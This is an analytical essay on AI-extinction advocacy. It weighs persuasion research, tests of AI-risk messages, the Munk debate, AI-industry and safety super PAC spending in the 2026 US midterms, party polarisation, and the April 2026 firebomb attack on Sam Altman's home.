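The first commenter granted that a lack of evidence counts against a claim that predicts plenty of evidence. If the thesis were that AI is *obviously* going to kill everyone, the disagreement among experts would be a strong reason to reject it. But MIRI expects that people won't agree about AI before it is too late, so its view predicts disagreement. The commenter also described the book as a short introduction meant to get the general public to take the danger seriously, and thought that any non-expert who came away as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares had made an error. The other commenter asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky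 and Soares had given the book that title.

The second commenter is right about the direction of the change. If being convinced would have made a reader more confident in the thesis, failing to be convinced must make them at least slightly less confident. Otherwise readers could expect to become more worried, on average, just by opening the book.

The size of the change depends on how convincing the reader expected the book to be. Suppose a reader gives the thesis a 20% chance, and expects a short popular book to convince a careful sceptic 30% of the time if the thesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the book fails to convince, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.8, and the reader's belief drops to 18%. If the reader had instead expected a definitive treatise to succeed 80% of the time if the thesis is true and 20% if it is false, its failure would reduce the reader's belief from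 20% to 6%.

The first commenter's defence of the book as an introduction is therefore reasonable, but the book's title claims near-certainty, which encourages readers to expect a decisive case. If Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to draw no conclusion from the gaps in a short book, they need to point readers to the longer argument, as they do with their online supplement. A reader who dismisses the thesis after reading only the book may also have missed a good argument for it.

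### What insults do to an audience

In 2014 Ashley Anderson and colleagues published a study of what they called the "nasty effect". They asked 1,183 Americans to read a balanced post about nanosilver (tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria) on an invented blog. Some participants saw polite comments below the post, while others saw comments that made similar points but included insults such as "idiot".

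People who already disliked nanotechnology saw more risk in it after reading rude comments, and people who supported it saw less, but the average perception of risk didn't change. The effect was small, and participants gave their opinions straight after reading.

Nanotechnology is one of the better comparisons for AI in this research, since it was also a new technology that most people knew little about. The study suggests that a quarrel in the comments under an article about AI could harden readers' opinions. But the insults came from anonymous commenters attacking each other, so the study didn't test what happens when the writer of the article does the insulting.

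In research published in 2018, Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka found that uncivil remarks reduced politicians' approval, even among their own supporters. This gives advocates reason to doubt that harshness at least pleases their own side, although they don't need approval in the way politicians do. Geoffrey Miller, for example, would accept being disliked if AI company staff resigned, and no experiment in this section measured resignations.

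People also disagree about what counts as an insult. Yudkowsky once posted a list of ten "obvious" reasons why advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, one of which was that nuclear weapons aren't smarter than humanity. One LessWrong reader admired the list but thought the word "obvious" implied that anyone who disagreed was a moron. Another saw nothing personal in it and asked how anyone could refute an argument if that was too much. The experiment on nanosilver used blatant insults, so it doesn't show whether "obvious" does any harm. But Yudkowsky could have left the word out without weakening any of his ten reasons.

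### Attack advertisements and radical flanks

In 2007, Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reviewed 111 studies of negative political campaigning. They found that attacks were somewhat more memorable than positive messages and taught voters more about the campaign, but found no reliable evidence that attacks win votes. Attacks tended to damage the attacker's reputation as well as the target's. They didn't reduce turnout, though they slightly lowered people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence it.

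O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 27 of the comparisons, with 29,035 participants. The average difference between positive and negative advertisements was an r of 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. The prediction interval ran from −0.42 to 0.41, one of the widest among the 30 choices they studied. Some attacks evidently work very well and others backfire badly, so an advocate can infer almost nothing about a particular attack from the average.

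This research counts almost any criticism of an opponent as negative, whether a candidate accurately describes a rival's voting record or calls the rival a crook. It therefore can't support a claim that criticising a company's conduct fails, or that doing so works better than criticising an executive's character.

Elections also differ from advocacy in who benefits from an attack. In a two-candidate race, any vote the attacker loses usually goes to the target. If an advocacy group attacks OpenAI unfairly, OpenAI gains sympathy and the group loses credibility that it needs for its next report. If the attack succeeds, it may benefit a less careful AI company rather than the group.

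One reader suggested that Connor Leahy might help more moderate advocates by acting as a radical flank. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on this effect. The 2,772 participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. Some also read about a more radical group in the same movement, whose demands, tactics or both were extreme.

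Participants supported the moderate group more when a radical group was present, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and participants identified with them more. The description of the moderates was the same in both cases. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but radical demands alone didn't.

This is evidence against the idea that asking for a total ban will make a modest safety law look attractive. A lawful campaign for a ban combines a radical demand with ordinary tactics, and in the experiments that combination didn't increase support for the moderates. However, the experiments didn't cover AI, and they measured support for a group in an online survey rather than support for a law after years of campaigning.

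They are also not a reason to use extreme tactics. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading that it had used extreme protest actions. A radical group can apparently help moderate groups in its movement while turning people against itself and the movement as a whole. In the experiments where moderates benefited, participants also read about separate organisations. A public that lumps Leahy, MIRI and Anthropic together as "doomers" might not make the comparison that helped the moderates.

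### Tests of messages about AI risk

Extinction from AI differs from most subjects in this research because few people have a settled opinion about it, nobody has experienced it, and experts disagree. People without firm opinions should be easier to persuade, but they may also forget the message sooner. So even small experiments that test arguments about AI extinction are better evidence than extrapolation from studies of topics such as toothbrushing.

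*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of three recent tests. Many critics object to anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as if they were human, for example by saying that they think or decide. Hou and colleagues recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, and 815 passed a reading test. Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about language models or recommendation systems. Half got a version with human-like wording and half got a version without it. For example, the first group read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

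The wording had little or no effect on people's opinions on several questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. But a separate group of 97 people changed their opinions substantially after reading articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They also described AI in more human terms.

This suggests that what a text says about AI matters more than whether it uses words like "think". Advocates could drop the wording that annoys critics and probably lose nothing. But the study doesn't show that frightening articles work better than calm ones, because Hou and colleagues didn't test a calm article about the same dangers. They also paid people to read carefully and excluded those who failed the reading test, while real audiences skim. And they asked for opinions immediately, so they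 could have missed an effect of repeated exposure to language that makes AI sound human.

Field's 2025 survey of AI experts included a small experiment with different kinds of warning. He assigned each expert at random to one of four readings:

- a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
- an essay by Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
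- an article from *WIRED* that didn't mention extinction, for comparison

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions more than the *WIRED* article did. Field thought people might be defensive or find it hard to revise their beliefs.

His experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each reading. With groups that size, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, although asking people twice lowers that threshold somewhat. Most choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review made a difference of about 0.2. The four texts also differed in author, tone and content, so a clear winner wouldn't have shown whether Russell's reputation or his reasoning made the difference.

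The experts' written complaints are more informative. One expert compared a reading to predictions that computers would equal the brain once they had as many transistors as it has neurons. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Several objected to extending a line on a graph into the future. These readers had heard similar arguments before and already had replies to them, which we would expect if earlier warnings had inoculated them, but also if the arguments are weak.

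*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a study of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that AI systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have. Audience members asked questions at the end.

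About 180 people came, and 89 filled in a survey before and after. They estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same estimate both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

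| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. People who attend a talk with this title aren't typical, as their starting average of about 50% shows. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left or lost interest may have been the least impressed. Others may have felt they were supposed to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

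They also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than if upward and downward changes had been equally common. They chose that hypothesis to fit the data, so no other hypothesis of this kind could give a higher figure. The result is strong evidence that more people raised their estimates than lowered them, but not that the talk caused the change or that the new estimates are more accurate.

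In the small sample in the table, people who had heard the arguments before didn't arrive with higher estimates than newcomers. They should have if the arguments raise a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and the change lasts. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may come across good objections. The two groups may also have differed in other ways from the start. A survey of the same people six months later would help to decide between these explanations.

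Soares answered objections, so the event resembles a refutational message. But everyone heard the objections, so we can't tell whether including them helped. None of the three studies varied the treatment of objections or separated the effect of the messenger from that of the message. Neither did the distraction experiments, which changed only the subject of the headlines. Detecting an advantage as small as O'Keefe's 0.08 would require roughly 600 people for each version of a message. An organisation that spends money on advertising could afford to run that test, with a follow-up a month later.

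### The Munk debate vote

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. 67% of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate and 64% afterwards. Under the rules, the side that gains support wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

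The vote is weak evidence that extinction arguments fail when someone competent answers them, though some people read it that way. Nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with the losing side, the people who bought tickets weren't a representative sample of the public, and there was no control group.

Even a debate that persuaded nobody could have produced this result. Suppose 9% of each side changed their vote because they were unsure, curious or confused by the wording. The motion would lose about 6 of its 67 points and gain about 3 of the other side's 33, so support would fall from 67% to 64%. The side that starts ahead has more supporters to lose, so rules that reward gains favour its opponent.

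Random switching can't explain the Harvard result as easily, because that audience started near the middle of the scale and nearly five times as many people moved up as down. Soares faced an interviewer, while Bengio and Tegmark faced two opponents who believed what they were saying. John Stuart Mill would have considered the Toronto audience better informed for hearing such opponents. Facing an interviewer may have helped Soares, but the events also differed in speakers, audience, year and question, and AI had advanced a great deal between them. To isolate the effect of a real opponent, someone would have to assign people at random to hear the same advocate either answering an interviewer or debating a critic.

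## When advocacy becomes party and election politics

Unlike the audience in Toronto, which voted on a claim about AI, voters in an election choose people, and few of them choose on AI alone. Some advocates take part in elections anyway, because legislators write the laws and the AI industry already spends heavily to influence who gets elected. Others think a movement that sides with one party will lose the other party's votes and start to exaggerate once it has elections to win.

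### What advocates could gain and lose

Advocates who worked quietly with officials had successes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its law. Few voters know about a policy that officials grant in private, so few object when the next officials take it away.

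Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the campaign group Humans First, wants advocates to build a broader base. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will legislate on AI with or without them, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He thinks persuasion alone can't match the industry's money, so advocates need allies with power of their own. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction, but he thinks advocates have to approach it indirectly and would court parents and people who live near data centres.

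Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that campaigning on other issues will lead to action on extinction risk, because a coalition formed around child safety and data centre moratoriums may drop extinction as soon as it has to bargain. He thinks advocates' best assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague preference for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, cites data centres' water use as an example of an issue where safety advocates and their would-be allies can't agree on the facts.

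In a 2025 survey by the organisation Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Leicht can cite this to argue that a popular movement would neglect existential risk, and McCoy can cite it to argue that advocates will never get a law on such a low-ranked issue without allies.

The harm done by a party label is easier to calculate. Most bills need 60 of the US Senate's 100 votes, because 41 senators can block a vote by refusing to end debate. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats were on course for at least 54 Senate seats and 258 of the 435 House seats, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. Even a united Democratic Party would therefore need up to six Republican senators to pass an AI law. If Trump vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber, including up to 13 Republican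 senators and about 32 Republican representatives.

Opponents of regulation need only 41 senators to block a bill that requires 60 votes. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that stopping or diluting a bill is much easier than passing one, so access to a few legislators is more useful to the industry than to advocates. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's best-known super PAC, also pointed to the 60-vote requirement. He has an interest in discouraging advocates, but he is right about the number of votes they need.

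Elections also make it harder to stay honest. A consultant with 30 seconds of airtime looks for whatever will sway the most voters by election day. If the ad gives viewers a false idea of AI, the consultant suffers no consequences, though an advocacy group eventually would.

### Should experts keep to their subject?

A former physicist who works on messaging for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has argued on LessWrong that AI experts should say nothing in public about any political dispute other than AI. The reasoning is that professionals get a hearing because of what they know, unlike influencers, whose followers want their opinions on everything.

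One writer uses an invented political dispute about alpine worms to avoid starting a real one. In the example, an expert who warns about AI posts an anti-worm opinion, which changes no one's mind about worms but loses the pro-worm half of the audience. The AI industry can then tell pro-worm politicians to ignore the expert, and perhaps everyone else who warns about AI. The writer's real example is a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton kept making political digs and Bernie Sanders, who probably agreed with them, kept steering him back to AI.

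Some readers replied that experts have already tried looking neutral and that the public no longer believes them. During the Covid pandemic, for example, some doctors defended breaking limits on gatherings for the sake of social justice. One reader thought such a doctor should state the medical risk, then say openly that the cause is worth it. Another suggested that if safety experts joined both political sides, each side would hear the warning from someone it trusted. The writer answered that an expert may be the first informed person a listener hears on the subject, and that few listeners will compare several experts.

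The advice is sensible for worms, and ControlAI can point to results in Britain, where over 100 politicians have signed its statement on extinction risk. But as one reader noticed, the advice doesn't settle what to do when the parties disagree about AI. The writer suggested describing each side's position fairly and then explaining how the risk from AI bears on it. That works for a question such as whether a ban would damage Europe's economy. But if a senator asks an expert whether Congress should override state AI laws, the expert can't give a useful answer without agreeing with somebody. The expert can still judge the bill without endorsing its sponsor, and give the same answer when the other party proposes it.

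### How AI safety acquired a party label

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report safety test results to the government. Executive orders don't need votes in Congress, so no Republican had voted for it and none had a reason to defend it. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office.

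The association with Biden outlasted the order. In February 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had called Anthropic "left-wing" and accused it of employing Democratic staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

Support for California's SB 1047 cut across party lines. Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote the bill in 2024, and Governor Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, while Elon Musk, who was backing Trump for president, supported it. The bill mattered more for its effect on AI companies, whose serious interest in elections dates from SB 1047, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of the bill and later endorsed other state laws.

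In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million. They wanted a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg he didn't think the launch would necessarily have happened without Anthropic's lobbying for state laws. That supports Richard Ngo's view that advocates provoke opposition by gaining power. But Andreessen Horowitz had already helped to fund Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, so it didn't need Anthropic to give it the idea of funding one for AI.

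Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods. It would support friendly candidates in both parties, attack a few critics as a warning to the rest, and talk to voters about whatever they already cared about. It has a Democratic affiliate, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. A Republican and a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer run it together. This bipartisan arrangement still annoyed the White House. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called the hiring of a "Schumer-operative" a "slap in the face".

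Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First later in 2025 to support candidates who want stricter rules. It too has separate arms for the two parties. Anthropic has given it $40 million, half of the $80 million it had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. In June 2026 two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers.

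At that point, the parties were more divided internally over AI than they were from each other. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, criticised the super PACs' spending during his state Senate campaign, and won.

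### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats "loudly demanding" new regulation that week.

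On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development, outside evaluators inside AI companies and international cooperation. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Vice President Vance suspected that regulation would protect the largest companies from small competitors. Accounts linked to the administration and the industry were among those attacking Coxon online.

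Advocates need to answer Trump and Vance differently. Vance questioned who gains from a rule, and an advocate can respond by drafting one that exempts small companies. Trump's charge of a "hoax" gives advocates nothing to negotiate. It also makes agreement politically risky for other Republicans, since a senator who supports a safety bill has to contradict the president.

Campaign money then began to follow party lines more closely. On 16 September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in several states. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. That month, a Democratic committee called Tomorrow Together entered the Senate races with $2.5 million in advertisements against Republicans Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger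 Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

The sorting by party was incomplete. Public First had announced $15 million in the summer for a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Guardrails Alliance chose a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, as one of its first three general-election targets.

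### Did the attacks on Alex Bores help him?

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. When he then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Winning the Democratic primary in that district practically guarantees the seat.

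Micah Lasher, another Democrat, won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Federal records show that Think Big spent over $8 million against Bores. NDTV Profit says that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, while Rogelberg puts the figure at $19 million, apparently because she includes other pro-safety groups. Lasher had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

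Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, claimed in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that "the backlash from their push" had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning.

Calvin is an ally of Bores, and the article cites no poll to support his claim that Bores was polling in single digits. Even if he is right, that is usual for a state legislator who has just entered a crowded race, because most voters haven't heard of him. Leading the Future began its attacks so early that there was hardly any earlier campaigning to compare with what followed. Bores then spent months asking for votes, and outside groups spent about twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

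The attacks could still have helped him. Voters may have rallied to a candidate whom billionaires disliked. Reporters gave him national coverage that few assembly members get. And some of the $15 million or more probably came because of the attacks, since donors who cared about AI safety could see that the race was a test case.

The explanation matters to the next legislator who considers writing an AI bill. If voters punish the industry for attacking a candidate, that legislator has little to fear, but if wealthy donors rescued Bores, a legislator without such donors might lose. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't receive the advertisements, or have polls from before and after each wave of them.

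Another primary gives reason for doubt. In Illinois, Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million attacking Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Think Big was supporting with a similar sum, and he lost. Nobody claims that those attacks lifted him. (Jackson had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, so he was an easier target than Bores.)

There is better evidence that the campaign hurt Leading the Future. After the Bores race, Brockman's employees objected to his donations. The man who beat Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that the super PAC should have backed Bores, according to an article reposted by Encode AI.

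Kovacevich thinks such spending is mainly a signal to other politicians. On that view, Leading the Future could call the race a success if legislators elsewhere became more cautious, even though Lasher supports the same rules. That effect is hard to measure because it would include bills that legislators decided not to write. Lasher thanked neither side, and told the two AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

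### Eleven targets and eleven defeats

In the November midterms, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together reportedly opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Those losses don't by themselves prove that standing with the AI industry ends careers, though some advocates talked as if they did. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

News reports confirm four of the defeats: Husted, Marshall, Gomez and Aaron Flint, a Republican running for the House in Montana. *How Democrats destroyed Turning Point's 'Red Wall' in the midterms* reports that in a fifth race, for an open House seat in Arizona, the Republican was on track to lose. Guardrails Alliance had named Jay Feely, the candidate for that seat, as a target in early October.

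Reports disagree about how much was spent against Gomez and Flint. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported a plan to spend $1.2 million in total against Flint, Feely and Gomez. After the election, UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that spending against Gomez and Flint totalled over $1 million, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported over $1 million against each. Both summarised the same TechCrunch article. The lower figure fits the original plan better.

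The next table compares the main groups. The figures for Leading the Future and Public First come from NDTV Profit.

| Group | What it wants | Reported spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national framework in place of state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won; two races were still undecided |
| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
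| Guardrails Alliance | Strong safety rules and less industry money in politics | $1.2 million planned against three candidates | Two lost and a third was behind |
| Tomorrow Together | More regulation of AI | $2.5 million announced against two senators | Both lost |

Success rates are a misleading way to compare the groups. Leading the Future had a rate of 85% and Public First 59%, but most of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the competitive races in which AI and crypto super PACs had spent money. Their side had lost nine of the twelve races that had a result by the morning after the election. The largest late AI spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost, even though committees linked to Leading the Future spent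 over $4 million supporting her.

The same caution applies to the eleven defeats. Democrats won nearly everywhere. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Suppose there was a 60% chance of a Democratic wave, and that in a wave each of the eleven candidates had a 95% chance of losing whatever the two groups did. The chance that all eleven would lose was then at least 0.6 × 0.95¹¹, or 34%. Groups that choose their targets late can also pick candidates who are already likely to lose. Tomorrow Together's move into the Senate races became public eleven days before the vote.

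The individual races point the same way:

- **Ohio.** Husted lost by about four percentage points although crypto groups had spent $64 million to help him. Tomorrow Together's advertisements in Ohio and Kansas together cost less than 4% of that.
- **Kansas.** Marshall also faced a secretive committee whose robocalls accused him of having performed abortions, which he denied. Gettys, in *Republicans blindsided as mystery 'pop-up' ads knife them from the right*, says that it spent heavily against him.
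- **Montana.** Leading the Future had supported Flint with more than $500,000, so both sides bought advertisements.
- **California.** The wave against Republicans can't explain Gomez's defeat, because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was also on the left. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting her as well as attacking him. Here its money might have mattered, but so might local discontent with Gomez, who had beaten another left-wing Democrat by less than three points in 2022.

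Showing that the spending worked would require comparing these candidates with similar ones on whom the groups spent nothing. The lack of such a comparison equally weakens Carson's claim that Graham's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you".

The results do weaken one argument for entering elections, that advocates are hopelessly outspent. Public First says it spent more than Leading the Future did. But much of Public First's money came from Anthropic, so this was partly a contest between AI companies and their investors. Leading the Future's backers also spend elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

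Outsiders can't fully check Public First's figure because its main organisation is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Federal filings in early November showed it passing about $24 million to its three super PACs (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The rest may have gone directly to advertising or to other committees. Advocates who ask AI companies to be open about their risks could start by naming these donors.

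### What the advertisements were about

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns that the two networks paid for. Both networks supported Trump to some audiences and attacked him to others. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, its sister committee American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, backing a Republican in one race and a Democrat in another. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

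Other ads were even blander. One for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Think Big supported, used the line "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down." One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump as saying that she "will never let you down". The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes the text as so generic that an AI might have written it. The ad didn't mention that Maloy has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, which would have been a reason for an AI safety group to like her.

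The consultants had a reason for this. In June, Rogelberg reported a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A committee that wants to elect someone will talk about the issues at the top of that list. It can then tell the winner that AI money helped, which may be all the donors want. This is a reasonable way to gain access to a legislator, but it doesn't inform the public about AI.

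Leading the Future's first attack on Bores was more informative. It argued that his law would "crush innovation" and fail to keep people safe, which voters could weigh against his reply. The advertisement also claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, which Popular Information found to be inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest. Later advertisements tied Bores to Palantir's contracts with US immigration enforcement, although he had left Palantir in 2019, according to AI CERTs. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, is a Leading the Future donor.

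Winning can also require a group to oppose people who agree with it. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Illinois primaries, committees on both sides worked against progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation of AI. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so Public First may have chosen shrewdly. But voters couldn't tell from the AI safety group's support which candidate would regulate AI most strictly.

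The arguments about AI survived best where candidates made them in person. Bores and Fiefia talked about their own bills. Manny Rutinel, who had worked on AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, centred his campaign for Congress on that record and won. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned extinction in his victory speech, saying that technology billionaires "build bunkers while warning" of the risk. He was questioning their sincerity more than arguing that the risk is real, but listeners still heard that the people building AI are worried about it.

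Most voters who thought about AI seem to have had data centres in mind, and forty-three cities voted to restrict them. A new member of Congress who was elected because of anger about electricity bills has a mandate to address those bills. McCoy would say this gets advocates a hearing, while Leicht would say it proves his point.

### Could advocates have avoided polarisation?

Voters' opinions on AI had not polarised, or sorted along party or group lines, by late 2025. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only about 10% of each were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults, a majority too large to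 come from one party, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

Koltai says that polls in the autumn of 2026 still showed distrust of AI in both parties. NBC's November exit poll, in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, allows a rough check. If Democrats won 55% of the vote and three-quarters of their voters gave this answer, those voters would account for about 41 of the 67 percentage points. The other 26 would have come from the remaining 45% of voters, so more than half of the people who didn't vote for a Democrat would also have given this answer.

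Politicians moved apart faster than voters. Trump calls the fears a hoax, while Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Voters often take their opinions from their party's leaders, so the polls may change. In 1997 Gallup found that a little under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only around four in ten Republicans. Felix de Simone, who organises for PauseAI US and used to work in environmental policy, had climate change in mind when he told Transformer that advocates must avoid polarisation "at all costs".

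Advocates couldn't have prevented all of it, however polite they were, because they didn't choose Trump's policy of light regulation and competition with China, or the unpopularity that made Democrats want to run against his allies. But the evidence so far is against the broader claim, made by one of Richard Ngo's critics, that any prominent issue in America will split voters by party. Republican voters kept worrying about AI after it became prominent in 2026, though if the climate polls are a guide, a split could take another decade to appear.

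Public First chose to recruit founders and candidates from both parties, while Tomorrow Together chose to work openly for one. Tomorrow Together can argue that Republicans were blocking regulation and that replacing them was the quickest remedy, and it got the result it wanted in the races it chose. But the same electoral wave defeated several Republicans whom Public First had supported because they favoured AI safety. Any AI bill in the new Senate will still need Republican votes, and fewer Republicans now in Congress have shown any interest in supporting one.

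## Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Some critics say that warnings of extinction push frightened people towards violence, because an AI law that needs votes from both parties may take years to pass and people who expect AI to kill everyone soon don't think they have that long. These critics can point to an attack in April 2026 on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

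### What is known about the attack

Early on 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he had come to California to kill Altman, and that he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down.

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The area's chief federal prosecutor said in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism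 if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy.

Much of what the public knows about his beliefs comes from the prosecution. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes a document that police found on him. It called for killing AI executives, and one part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Agents write such statements to justify an arrest, which requires far less evidence than a conviction.

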